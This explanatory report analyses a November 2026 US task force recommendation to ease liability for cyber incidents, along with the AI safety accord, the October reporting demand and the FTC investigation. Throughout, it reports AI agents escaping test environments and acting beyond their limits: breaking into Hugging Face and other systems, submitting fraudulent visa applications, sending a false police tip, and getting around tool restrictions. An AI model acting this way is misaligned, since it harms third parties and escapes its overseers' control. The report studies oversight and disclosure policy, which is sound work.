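# The Trump AI task force's November 2026 recommendation to ease liability for cyber incidents

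## The task force, the accord with AI companies and the legal terms

On November 12, 2026, officials of President Donald Trump's task force on artificial intelligence (AI) recommended that federal agencies ease their liability and enforcement policies for cyber incidents for at least 12 months, hoping that companies would share more information. Published accounts differ on who would benefit. The Chinese financial news site 金融界, in *白宫呼吁放宽责任追究 鼓励AI企业上报安全事件* (2026), cited an unnamed official who described relief for companies that build AI models. A Reuters story in The Express Tribune, *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026), cited an administration spokesperson on ways to let banks, energy companies and other critical businesses talk about attacks without fear of legal consequences.

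A cyber incident is unauthorized access to a computer system, or disruption of one, by a person or an AI agent. An AI agent is an AI model that acts on computer systems by itself to complete a task. Agents are the main reason the subject reached the White House. Over the summer of 2026, an agent belonging to OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, broke out of its testing environment and attacked Hugging Face, an AI platform. OpenAI and other AI companies then disclosed a series of further breakouts. The Express Tribune reported that the disclosures often came weeks or months after the events, and sometimes only after independent researchers had found out. The government was therefore worried about both the attacks and how late it was learning of them.

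### The task force

Trump calls the task force the Super Intelligence Force, after "super intelligence," his preferred name for AI. He announced it on social media on Sunday, October 4, according to ABC News' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), an Associated Press story, and Geller's *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (2026), which quotes his post. The Wall Street Journal had reported the news the day before, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026). 金融界 dates the task force's start to late September, but October 4 is the better date because it rests on Trump's own announcement. 金融界 probably confused the task force with the safety accord that Trump and the AI companies signed on September 29.

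Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force, and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, is a vice chair. Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting* also lists Scott Kupor, who runs the federal government's personnel office, as a vice chair, but Emergent is a software vendor and its article gets the date of the November meeting wrong. Trump's post named these three and Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection and competition agency. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) adds Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as members. The task force reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

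The task force has no statutory authority or budget, according to *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026), which is why it could only offer advice in November. Waiving a fine, closing an investigation or rewriting a reporting rule requires an agency with the relevant statutory power. Its members' other jobs do give it more reach than its legal status suggests. Ferguson had already opened an FTC investigation into OpenAI and Anthropic when Trump appointed him. Geller noted that the project did not include the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), whose main job is to help infrastructure companies defend their networks. Its absence is odd because the task force would soon be discussing how those companies report attacks.

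Trump told the task force to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies, infrastructure providers, consumers, public interest groups and religious organizations. Vinh Nguyen, the National Security Agency's former chief AI officer, described a narrower job in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success*, which was to put the accord into practice. Nguyen expected Clayton to let the companies that signed the accord set up a self-regulatory organization, a private body that writes and enforces rules for its own industry. Clayton oversaw one for brokers as chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the stock market regulator.

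Early signals about punishment were harsher than that forecast might suggest. In mid-October, *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) described an administration that had embraced legal liability as its means of enforcing AI safety. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reported that the task force held its first official meeting on October 15 and adopted a charter giving it 120 days for its work. The task force also told AI companies to report incidents or face consequences, but four weeks later its officials were recommending leniency.

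### The accord

Six companies signed the accord. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the signatories as Sundar Pichai for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, a newsletter of the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, list the same companies. 金融界 lists only five, leaving out xAI, but introduces them with "including", so it doesn't contradict the other two sources. Microsoft and Amazon attended the event but declined to sign.

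The text is short, a page of commitments and a page of signatures. Companies that train and deploy frontier models, the most capable ones, should set up four layers of control:

- Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, both in training and after release. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks.
- An internal team checks that those controls work and that somebody fixes the problems they reveal.
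- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls as well.
- An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of these people and sees to it that the company acts on them.

The first layer contains the commitment most relevant to the summer's incidents: companies should ensure that their models do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways. Three of the six signers had disclosed recent incidents. Anthropic had reported four in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments and then accessed other organizations' systems without authorization, and Meta and OpenAI had disclosed other testing incidents.

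But the reports in this scheme go to higher levels within the company. In Mascellino's summary, no layer requires a developer to tell a government agency, or the owner of the computer its model entered, what happened. The companies agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices, and by November Michael was working on standards for reporting incidents. But the accord itself left a gap in external reporting, and the November recommendation proposed an incentive to fill roughly that gap.

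The accord is also nonbinding. It creates no new regulatory requirements and, according to Stan, came with no penalties or timeline. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI firms should police themselves. The text states that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. The first deadlines came only in December, including one at the end of that month for hiring the outside auditors, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). A company that ignores the accord therefore breaks no rule just by doing so. It might still face some legal risk, because the FTC can treat a broken public promise as a deceptive practice, but it is an open question whether a signature at the White House counts as a promise to consumers.

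An executive order that Trump signed on June 2, 2026 had already set up two other voluntary arrangements. Under one, companies can give the government access to their frontier models for testing up to 30 days before release, according to Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* (2026). An earlier version had 90 days, according to Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026). The other is a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities. It is probably the group of AI developers and essential-service providers that the White House announced in July, according to Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026).

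### What "liability" covers

To ease liability could mean several things, because a company may face more than one opponent after a cyber incident.

Regulatory liability is exposure to fines, orders or other action by a government agency. For example, the FTC may order a company to overhaul its security after finding that the company misled customers about it.

Private lawsuits come from people or businesses that were harmed. For example, customers might sue a bank after thieves take their account data, or a business might sue an AI company for the cost of rebuilding servers that an AI agent damaged.

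Prosecutors can bring criminal charges against individuals as well as companies. In 2022 a federal jury convicted Joseph Sullivan, Uber's former security chief, of obstructing an FTC investigation by concealing a data breach.

The task force's officials addressed federal agencies, and 金融界 describes limits on regulatory liability. Companies would still face other legal risks. If an agency waives its own fine, customers can still sue under statutes and court decisions that the agency doesn't control. The Justice Department decides whether to bring or drop federal criminal charges, and state attorneys general enforce state laws and need not follow a federal task force. Even complete relief from regulators might not persuade a company to report an incident, because its lawyers will consider all these risks first and may worry in particular that a candid report to an agency will become evidence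 in a lawsuit.

Agencies have two main ways to offer such relief. The looser one is enforcement discretion, an agency's freedom to decide which violations it pursues. For example, if a company reports a breach two weeks late, the agency might send a warning letter instead of seeking a fine. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), the Supreme Court held that courts should generally presume they cannot review a decision not to enforce. But the company has still broken the law, and the agency's next chairman may decide to pursue the violation. Federal law generally gives the government five years to seek a civil fine, so a company could still be fined after twelve months of lenient enforcement ended, unless the agency also promised not to pursue violations from that period.

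A safe harbor is a rule or commitment that protects a company from a penalty if it meets stated conditions, such as prompt reporting. The Environmental Protection Agency has had one since the 1990s. It drops the punitive part of a fine for companies that discover their own violation, disclose it within 21 days, correct it and meet some further conditions. Legislatures can go further by extending safe harbors to private lawsuits. Under a 2018 Ohio law, a business that maintains a recognized cybersecurity program gets a defense against certain data breach claims.

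For information sharing, whether leniency is left to an agency's discretion or set out in a safe harbor seems to matter more than how generous it is. A company decides whether to report before the agency reacts, so it can count on leniency only if it knows the conditions in advance. The phrase "limits on regulatory liability" could mean either discretion or a safe harbor.

### Developers and operators

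A developer is a company that builds AI models, such as OpenAI or Anthropic. An operator is a company or public body that runs critical infrastructure, the sectors vital to the economy and to security. The Express Tribune gives banking, energy and emergency services as examples. If a developer's agent escapes from a test and gets into a bank's payment system, both companies have a cyber incident, and they have different reasons to keep quiet about it.

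The developer has to explain why its agent was able to get out and why nobody stopped it. It holds the agent's logs and instructions, which other developers would need to prevent a repeat. The bank has to explain why its defenses failed and say whether it told its regulators and customers in time. It knows which weakness let the agent in, and other banks would want to know that too, preferably the same day.

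Relief for the developer does little for the bank, and vice versa. Banks mostly fall outside the FTC's jurisdiction and answer to banking regulators, so if only the FTC were lenient about reported incidents, the developer would benefit and the bank would not. The bank could even be worse off, because a developer that felt free to report everything might describe the weakness in the bank's defenses and so give the bank's regulators information to act on. If only banking regulators were lenient, the bank could report freely, but the developer would still have good reason to wait. The two published accounts of the November meeting therefore describe policies with different effects, though both would ease liability for cyber incidents.

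Some cases fit neither description neatly. A developer can itself be attacked. A criminal can also use a developer's AI model to attack a power company, in which case the developer supplied the tool but its agent did not misbehave on its own. Hugging Face, the best-known target of 2026, is not a bank, an energy company or an emergency service, but the federal government's list of critical sectors has long included information technology. Whether relief for operators would have covered Hugging Face depends on which definition an agency chose.

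## What officials recommended on November 12, 2026

The task force met at the White House on Thursday, November 12. EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026) and The Express Tribune both give that date. Emergent puts both the meeting and an official announcement of the policy on November 14, a Saturday, but its article also refers to "the Thursday meeting". Its author probably used the publication date by mistake.

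### Who attended and what they discussed

The meeting was not public, and the fullest account of it comes from the unnamed official in 金融界. By that account, at least seven officials attended: Clayton, the chair; Michael and Kupor, two of the vice chairs; Ferguson, the FTC chairman; Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick; Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy; and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, who coordinates federal cybersecurity policy.

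Clayton said more private companies might join the accord and that he was still working with its signers on common industry standards. Michael discussed the incident-reporting rules he was drafting with AI companies. Kupor and Cairncross described efforts to protect critical infrastructure and government systems from AI-driven attacks. The official attributed no remarks to Ferguson, whose view would be important because he is the only one of the seven who runs an agency that regularly brings cases against companies over poor data security.

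Lutnick, Kratsios and Cairncross discussed the testing of AI models before release under the June executive order. The Commerce Department does this testing through its Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, alongside the National Security Agency. Officials at the center had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). Such tests can show what a model is able to do, but not what happens in a company's own test environment, which is where OpenAI's agent was before it broke out. The government depends largely on companies to report what happens there.

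Officials seem to have discussed developers and operators separately at the meeting. Constantin (2026) retells the Reuters story in *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting* and lists two ideas: national standards for developers to report safety incidents, and ways for operators to come forward without fear of legal consequences. In that account, only the second idea includes legal relief.

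### What the task force asked of agencies

The detailed accounts seem to go back to three sources inside the administration. Reuters relied on a statement from a spokesperson. The story in 金融界, which credits the Chinese technology site IT之家, relies on the unnamed official. Emergent's article has nearly the same details about the meeting, so it probably retells the same original and shouldn't count as a separate source. *Phew! Some Regulatory Relief for AI Hacks* (Uren, 2026) quotes a statement the task force issued on November 13.

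The spokesperson's statement and the one from November 13 are probably different texts. Constantin's article, which cites the Reuters story, appeared at about 3 a.m. Washington time on November 13, so the spokesperson's statement must have gone out by then. A fuller statement later that day would explain why The Express Tribune reports only that officials "discussed options" and doesn't mention 12 months, while Uren describes a request to agencies.

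One of the task force's two reasons for leniency was that, in its words, "prior standards for taking regulatory action in response to cyber incidents may be outdated". The official in 金融界 said almost the same thing. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes a newsletter from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, makes the slightly different claim that existing cybersecurity standards may be outdated because more capable AI increases the threat to organizations' defenses.

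These two standards lead to different policies. If a rule gives power companies 30 days to install a software fix, but AI agents learn to exploit new flaws within hours, the security standard is too weak. A company can meet it and still be vulnerable, so the natural remedy is a stricter rule. An agency might also have a rule to open a case whenever thieves get more than a certain number of customer records. If AI makes such thefts common even at careful companies, a theft is weaker evidence of negligence, and the agency will punish many companies that did nothing unusual, which is an argument for leniency. The wording Uren quotes is about this second kind of standard, and a direct quotation deserves more weight than a summary of a newsletter.

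The other reason was a "chilling effect," in which companies that expect punishment keep quiet. Here too the accounts differ slightly. In Uren's account, the task force feared the effects of a wave of strict enforcement in the current environment, while the official in 金融界 blamed the old standards themselves. Neither account gives an example of a company that stayed silent because it feared a regulator. AI companies did disclose their agents' breakouts late, but The Express Tribune does not say why. Fear of an agency could explain the delay, but so could embarrassment or fear of lawsuits.

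Newsroom America has the most complete list of what the task force wanted:

- For at least 12 months, agencies should be flexible toward companies that voluntarily report vulnerabilities and incidents in good faith.
- Rules on incident reporting should be clearer and overlap less.
- Operators should have stronger protection from punitive regulatory or administrative action.
- The government and private companies should share more information.

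It is unclear how lenient agencies would be under the first item. The word "flexibility" suggests they would decide case by case. 金融界 says agencies would set a 上限 (ceiling) on regulatory liability, but that is probably just a translation of "limits", the word in Emergent's English version, so it isn't good evidence of a proposed maximum fine.

The first item also covers vulnerabilities, meaning weaknesses that nobody has necessarily exploited yet. The Express Tribune and Uren mention these too, but 金融界 mentions only major security incidents. The difference could matter a lot if, for example, a power company finds that outsiders can reach its control systems through a forgotten remote login. Other power companies would want to know before an attack, but by reporting the weakness, the company may be admitting that it broke a security rule for years, and it has no emergency to get help with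 in return. Leniency that began only with an attack would not help that company.

Calls for less overlap predate the task force. In March 2026, Cairncross wanted incident reporting that "makes sense to industry" and wasn't too burdensome, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Cyber Leader Explores Changes in Incident Reporting Rules* (2026). In September, *GAO report spotlights industry’s concerns about overlapping cybersecurity regulations* (Geller, 2026) described a report by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, in which representatives of three infrastructure sectors complained that conflicting and redundant rules made their jobs much more difficult. This part of the recommendation addresses the burden of reporting more than the fear of it. An operator that must send several agencies different forms by different deadlines loses staff time during an emergency,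 even if none of those agencies would fine it. Simpler rules would take longer to arrive than leniency, since agencies generally must follow a formal process to amend them, but they wouldn't lapse after 12 months.

The word "punitive" qualifies the protection for operators. An agency that followed the advice could presumably still order a power company to close the forgotten login, and would hold back only the fine. Newsroom America also lists this protection separately from the 12 months of flexibility, and without the condition that the report be voluntary. The task force may have meant the protection to cover even reports that the law requires, or the summary may have left out the condition.

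### Who would get relief

Accounts differ most on who would benefit. *IA : les États-Unis veulent laisser les modèles jouer en paix* (2026), in the French trade publication LeMagIT, describes a recommendation that agencies be lenient with AI companies whose models carry out cyberattacks.

| Account | Who gets relief | In return for what |
|---|---|---|
| 金融界 | AI companies | Reporting major security incidents |
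| The Express Tribune | Operators | Giving details of vulnerabilities and attacks |
| Uren | Organizations that fall victim to AI-powered attacks | Reporting voluntarily and in good faith |
| Newsroom America | Companies affected by AI-driven attacks, with extra protection for operators | Reporting voluntarily and in good faith |
| LeMagIT | AI companies whose models carry out attacks | Nothing, in its opening summary |

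Suppose a developer's agent escapes from a test and breaks into a power company's billing system, and both companies report it to the government the next day.

According to 金融界, the developer, unlike the power company, has earned some leniency. The policy would apply to few companies, but those companies may know about break-ins that the victims never noticed, so the government might hear of escapes it would otherwise miss.

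In The Express Tribune's version, by contrast, the developer would have to follow whatever reporting standards came out of Michael's work and would get no legal relief in return. The policy would cover far more companies, but only in critical sectors, so a clothing retailer with the same break-in would not benefit.

The retailer does qualify in the versions from Uren and Newsroom America, because there the test is whether AI powered the attack. But a retailer that finds an intruder using a stolen password often can't tell whether the intruder is a person or an AI agent. If leniency depends on the answer, the retailer's lawyers may want to investigate for a few weeks before they let anyone report the attack, which is the delay the task force wanted to avoid. An agency could prevent this by accepting reports of any attack that might have involved AI.

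LeMagIT's version is the hardest to reconcile with the stated purpose. If agencies spared a developer whenever its model carried out an attack, they would treat a developer that hid the break-in the same as one that reported it, and the government would give up its penalties without gaining any information.

The task force probably had attacked companies mainly in mind, particularly operators. The evidence is less direct than Uren's summary suggests, because "organizations that fall victim" is his own phrase and the words he quotes from the statement don't name a beneficiary. But the task force's reasoning fits victims much better than developers. Regulators have acted against breached companies for decades, so there are existing standards that could have become outdated. Escaped agents became a serious regulatory problem only in 2026, so there was hardly time for a standard on them to form,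 let alone become outdated. Newsroom America gives the threat to organizations' defenses as the reason, which is also a problem for defenders. The complaint about duplicated reporting comes from infrastructure companies, which answer to several regulators at once.

The official in 金融界 knew what went on at the meeting, and according to the story's opening sentence, the aim is to get AI companies to report. But the more specific points attributed to the official, about outdated standards, the chilling effect and the 12 months, closely match the public statement and don't mention AI companies. The story mentions AI companies again when it contrasts leniency for developers with the administration's earlier threats, but that passage reads as the reporter's own analysis. A reporter who heard about Michael's standards for developers and legal relief for operators in the same conversation could easily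 have combined the two. Or the official may have understood the policy's purpose better than the public statement conveyed it.

金融界 calls the recommendation a reversal of the task force's October warning to developers, but there may have been no reversal if the relief is for attacked companies. In September, Treasury Secretary Bessent, who later joined the task force, told a House committee that the best way to guarantee safety was to hold AI creators liable for what they build (Bracken, 2026, *Treasury’s Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs*). An administration can hold that view and still reduce liability for a power company that somebody else's agent broke into. Bessent's statement is only weak evidence against a reversal, because administrations change their minds and this one was under pressure to find out about incidents sooner.

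Developers may still be covered. Flexibility for "companies that voluntarily report" incidents in good faith, read alone, would include a developer that reports its own agent's escape. Ferguson's presence gives this reading practical importance, because the FTC was already investigating two developers and could have applied the advice to them. A developer could reasonably argue for leniency but would be unwise to count on it.

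LeMagIT's version has the least support because no other account suggests leniency for the attacks themselves. LeMagIT has the same publisher as Cybersecurity Dive, the American trade site that Uren links to for the task force's statement. A translation error may have changed a reference to companies hit by AI attacks into one to AI companies whose models carry out attacks, though this is a guess.

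### What the accounts leave open

No account specifies which agencies should hold back. 金融界's list of people at the meeting includes the head of the FTC but nobody from the banking, energy or health regulators that many operators worry about most. CISA was missing too, and Geller (2026) reported in *As the White House touts its AI task force* that experts were concerned the group could struggle to work with operators without it.

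It is just as unclear which incidents count. The statement refers to "cyber incidents" in general, Newsroom America's summary to AI-driven attacks, and 金融界 to major security incidents. An ordinary ransomware attack, in which criminals lock a hospital's files and demand payment, fits the first description and possibly the third. It fits the second only if the criminals used AI, as many probably did by late 2026. A near miss, such as an AI agent that got out of its test environment but didn't enter anyone else's system, might fit none of them, although other developers could learn a lot from it.

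The word "voluntarily" could exclude many of the most important reports, because operators in several sectors are already legally required to report serious incidents. On an ordinary reading, a required report isn't voluntary, so a power company might get leniency for reporting a minor intrusion but not for reporting a blackout. Agencies could avoid this by treating a report as voluntary if it arrives before the deadline or contains more than the law requires. They could also rely on the separate protection for operators, if that protection really does come without the condition.

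No account of the task force's advice defines good faith. The term would presumably exclude a company that lies. It is less clear whether it would cover a company that reports a break-in promptly but omits that its own engineers had warned of the weakness, or a developer that comes forward only after a journalist has called. The summer's late disclosures make the second case a practical concern. The conditions in the Environmental Protection Agency's safe harbor would help to settle that question, but the accounts mention no comparable test.

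If leniency covers past incidents, companies that have kept a break-in secret since the spring will have a reason to report it now, and the government may learn something useful. But it would also reward those companies for waiting, and it might help developers already under investigation. If only new incidents qualify, companies will probably keep the old ones secret.

The accounts also don't specify whether the incident, the report or the agency's decision has to fall within the 12 months. Counted from the statement, that period would run until mid-November 2027, though Uren reports that it could be longer, depending on how things develop. If it isn't extended, it's unclear whether the eased liability would cover a bank that discovers in December 2027 that an agent got into its systems in October, or one that reports an incident in October 2027 and is still waiting for its regulator's decision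 in late December.

Nothing described in any of the accounts binds an agency, so each one could adopt all, part or none of the advice. This uncertainty is simpler for a company with one regulator than for a large bank, which has several. The bank could tell a lenient regulator about an attack and then face a penalty from another that had never changed its policy.

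## The October 2026 warning to AI companies and the FTC investigation

On October 9, nearly five weeks before it recommended easing liability, the task force sent AI companies a much harsher message about reporting incidents. This came after Anthropic disclosed that its models had misused government websites.

### What Anthropic disclosed

On Thursday, October 8, Anthropic told the State Department that a model it was testing had submitted 20 applications for temporary visas, one in May and 19 in August. The model used the form on the department's public website. A State Department official told Curi, Caputo and Fried (*Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*, 2026) that the department processed none of the applications and that the model never hacked or compromised its systems. Philadelphia police separately said that an Anthropic model had sent them a false tip about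 a homicide.

Anthropic briefed the task force the next day and published its own account, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which sorts the cases into four groups: Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, reached data that should have required a token or payment, or got around limits on its own web tool. Some of the websites belonged to federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal and the behavior much less severe than the cybersecurity incidents it had reported in July and September.

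The task force called this "unauthorized and fraudulent use of government and other systems". "Fraudulent" fits the visa applications better than "unauthorized", because anyone may open a public form and the problem was what the model submitted. Running commands on somebody else's server is much closer to a break-in, but Anthropic doesn't say whether the server was a government agency's. The difference could matter because the November recommendation concerns cyber incidents. If an agency defined those narrowly as unauthorized access or disruption, a fraudulent visa application might not qualify for leniency, however quickly the developer reported it.

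Whether Anthropic reported late depends on whether the delay is counted from the incidents or from their discovery. The government learned of the first application about five months after the model sent it. But according to the task force, Anthropic discovered the incidents only in late September, so it took at most about two and a half weeks to report them. That would have met the 21-day limit in the Environmental Protection Agency's safe harbor, which runs from discovery. Counting from discovery is fairer to companies, which can't report incidents they don't know about, but it gives developers little reason to check their logs quickly.

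### What the task force demanded

The task force's leaders gave their statement to Curi and colleagues, who printed it in full. They expected Anthropic to be open at once with the affected organizations and the public, and to provide "remediation services" to those organizations and to any Americans who had suffered harm. They then extended the demand to every AI company:

- disclose incidents involving its models immediately;
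- repair any harm quickly;
- work with the owners of the affected systems to prevent a repeat;
- cooperate fully with federal and state law enforcement;
- put concrete safeguards in place.

This was "not optional", they wrote, and they would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility".

Officials told Curi and colleagues that they were now "mandating" reports, but the leaders cited no statute or regulation. They appealed to the government's responsibility to protect its systems and to a memorandum of understanding with AI companies, which is presumably the accord. The accord is nonbinding and doesn't require reports to the government, and Microsoft and Amazon, which the demand also covered, hadn't signed it. The task force also has no statutory authority of its own.

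The leaders didn't specify a penalty, as Curi and colleagues pointed out, but the warning still has force because the government can hurt a developer in other ways. The Pentagon, for example, can label a company a supply chain risk, and the company can lose defense business as a result. Emil Michael said in September that this label still applied to Anthropic, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic faces different government responses as Pentagon battle continues* (2026), even though Commerce Secretary Lutnick had just suggested that Anthropic and Trump were "in tune". A developer could reasonably fear such consequences but couldn't predict what would trigger them.

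It also could not easily tell what to report. The statement does not define an incident, set a deadline in hours or days, or name an office to receive the reports. Anthropic's four groups of cases show how much the definition matters. If every attempt by a model to get around a limit on its own web tool counts as an incident, a large developer might have to send reports constantly, and the few serious ones would be hard to find. If only break-ins count, Anthropic would not have had to report the visa applications.

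### The charter and the 120-day clock

Work on a reporting system began only after the demand. The task force adopted its charter at its first official meeting, on October 15, so its 120-day window ends on February 12, 2027. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, dates the warning to AI companies to the same week as the meeting, but Curi and colleagues had published it six days before the meeting, so it did not result from the charter.

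At the meeting, the task force assigned Michael to build a system for developers to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its restrictions). Clayton and Cairncross would run a working group on the accord. The task force also commissioned a report on AI risk from the President's Council of Advisers on Science and Technology. According to Gold, the report will examine threats to computer systems and critical infrastructure, biological and other uses of AI that could be peaceful or harmful, and ways to control models and hold someone responsible for them. Stan, citing a White House account given to Bloomberg, notes that the meeting did not cover any new laws or rules.

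In mid-October, developers faced a demand to report immediately, but the official in charge of the reporting system had just been assigned to it. Michael was still drafting the rules on November 12, four weeks into the window. The 12 months of leniency that the task force proposed that day would outlast the window by about nine months. If nobody extends the window, other officials will have to judge whether leniency brought in more reports.

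### The FTC's legal basis

The task force couldn't compel anyone to answer, but the FTC under Andrew Ferguson could. CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* that the agency had opened its investigation of the two companies in the summer. Walker (2026) reported in *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* that the investigation became public on September 30, the day after the companies signed the accord, amid scrutiny of incidents they had not previously disclosed. The investigation can't have been a response to the visa applications, since Anthropic hadn't yet told the government about them.

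The FTC is relying on Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices. Roughly, a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that affects their choices. It is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause consumers substantial injury that they can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. Section 5 doesn't mention AI or impose a general duty to report incidents.

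In a deception case, the FTC would compare what a developer told customers with what it knew. If a developer advertised that it tested its models in sealed environments while its engineers were recording repeated escapes, the FTC could argue that the advertisement misled people who chose the product partly because they thought the company was careful. The FTC might have an unfairness case if an agent broke into another company's servers and took personal data, because the people whose data was taken could not have prevented it.

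The visa applications fit neither theory well. At most, they wasted a government department's time, and no consumer seems to have lost anything. The FTC could still use them as evidence that Anthropic's safeguards were weaker than its marketing suggested, if it found marketing that made specific enough claims about those safeguards.

### Subpoenas and demands for testimony

On October 14, the FTC sent both companies civil investigative demands, which are subpoenas an agency uses to gather evidence before deciding whether to sue. Each was more than 50 pages long, according to *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026). The agency asked for documents about security incidents and safeguards. It also asked for marketing materials and privacy policies, which it would need for a deception case. A person familiar with the investigation told Curi that other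 AI organizations would receive demands later and that the FTC planned to make top executives testify. OpenAI said it would "engage constructively" with the agency, according to *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents* (Stanciuc, 2026).

Unlike the October 9 demand, these subpoenas gave OpenAI and Anthropic an enforceable duty, from mid-October, to give the FTC their records of the incidents it asked about. A company can ask the FTC to narrow or withdraw a civil investigative demand, but if it refuses to comply, the FTC can ask a federal court to order it to. Hiding records could also be a crime, as the conviction of Uber's former security chief showed. But the FTC collects such records to build a case, usually over months and in confidence, so the process does little to help a power company that needs to know within days which weakness an agent used.

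The investigation grew again on October 26, when the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. An FTC spokesperson told Curi that people at other AI companies had also received such demands, but did not name the companies (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*).

Anthropic was pitching its shares to investors that same day, ahead of its first public offering. It had warned them in its registration filing that it would probably continue to receive disproportionate government scrutiny, and that the FTC investigation could lead to significant costs and changes to the design of its models. These warnings aren't forecasts, because investors can sue over a risk left out of such a filing, which gives companies a legal incentive to list everything that might go wrong. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is better evidence of disproportionate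 scrutiny than the demands for testimony, which Curi thought appeared to bear out the complaint. The demands are weak evidence because OpenAI had received the same kind of subpoena and people at other companies also had to testify.

Anthropic's warning mentions costs and design changes, which are more realistic worries than a large immediate fine. The FTC generally can't seek a civil penalty for a first violation of Section 5. It usually gets an order restricting the company's conduct, often for 20 years, and can seek penalties of more than $50,000 per violation if the company breaks that order. Facebook agreed in 2019 to pay $5 billion over violations of a 2012 order. So if the FTC followed the November advice by waiving only fines, a developer with no earlier order against it would gain almost nothing. To help that developer, the FTC would have to drop the case or settle for a milder order.

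Every step that became public between September 30 and October 26 widened the investigation. Ferguson attended the November 12 meeting, but the unnamed official whose account appeared in 金融界 didn't mention any change to the investigation. FTC investigations are mostly confidential, so the agency could have narrowed this one without outsiders noticing, though Anthropic would probably have wanted to tell investors about the change.

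### Did November reverse October?

金融界 describes the November recommendation as a reversal, from punishing developers to rewarding them with reduced liability. It notes that the administration had earlier said it could use existing law to punish companies that released unsafe products, and that the task force had threatened developers with unspecified consequences if they didn't report and deal with incidents.

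This description has considerable merit. In October the task force's leaders wrote that reporting was not optional, but in November the task force wanted agencies to be flexible with companies that report "voluntarily". If developers already had a duty to report, it's hard to see which of their reports would be voluntary. The leaders also gave Anthropic no credit in October for coming forward on its own. They publicly described its conduct as fraudulent, and within three weeks the FTC had subpoenaed it and demanded that its executives testify. The FTC may well have planned both steps before Anthropic disclosed anything about the visa applications. Even so, another developer with an embarrassing incident in its logs could easily have concluded that disclosure would do it more harm than good, which is the chilling effect the task force complained about in November.

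On the other hand, the October threat was aimed at companies that report late, repair too little or refuse to take responsibility. The leaders did not threaten to punish a developer merely because its agent had escaped. The task force could therefore keep the threat for companies that hide incidents and offer leniency to those that report them. Newsroom America's summary supports this reading, because the flexibility it describes is only for companies that report in good faith. Applied to particular companies, the October and November positions conflict less than their tone suggests:

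| What the company does | October demand | November recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| A developer reports its agent's escape at once and pays for the damage | It has done what the task force asked | Leniency, if developers qualify at all |
| A developer reports an escape only after outside researchers have found it | Unspecified consequences | Leniency is doubtful, as the report may not count as voluntary |
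| A developer never reports an escape | Unspecified consequences | No leniency |
| A bank promptly reports an attack by somebody else's agent | Does not apply | Leniency |

The table includes the bank because the November advice was probably meant mainly for attacked companies, while the October demand was for AI companies. If so, the task force was stricter with AI developers than with attacked companies, and the November advice did not reverse the October demand.

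Paying for repairs is also consistent with both positions. In October the leaders wanted developers to remedy any harm, and in November the task force wanted agencies to hold back from punishing them. For example, a developer could rebuild a victim's servers at its own expense and still avoid a fine.

The October and November positions are compatible, but the task force probably didn't plan them together. In October the leaders offered nothing to companies that reported promptly, although Anthropic's disclosure was an obvious occasion to do so. No account of the November meeting describes an official presenting leniency as the other half of the October demand. It seems more likely that the task force began with a threat, found during October that it also needed companies' cooperation, and added an incentive. The threat is also the weaker of the two, because it came without a legal basis or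 a stated penalty, and leniency is worth little to a company that expects no punishment for silence.

金融界's first example, the threat to punish unsafe products, is harder to reconcile with leniency because it concerns what a developer did before the incident, such as testing an agent in an environment it could easily leave. The FTC's investigation partly concerns the same conduct, since the agency asked for records of safeguards as well as incidents. If leniency covers developers, one that tested carelessly but reported promptly might avoid a penalty for the carelessness. That would be a real retreat from holding developers responsible for what they build, even if the demand to report remained in force.

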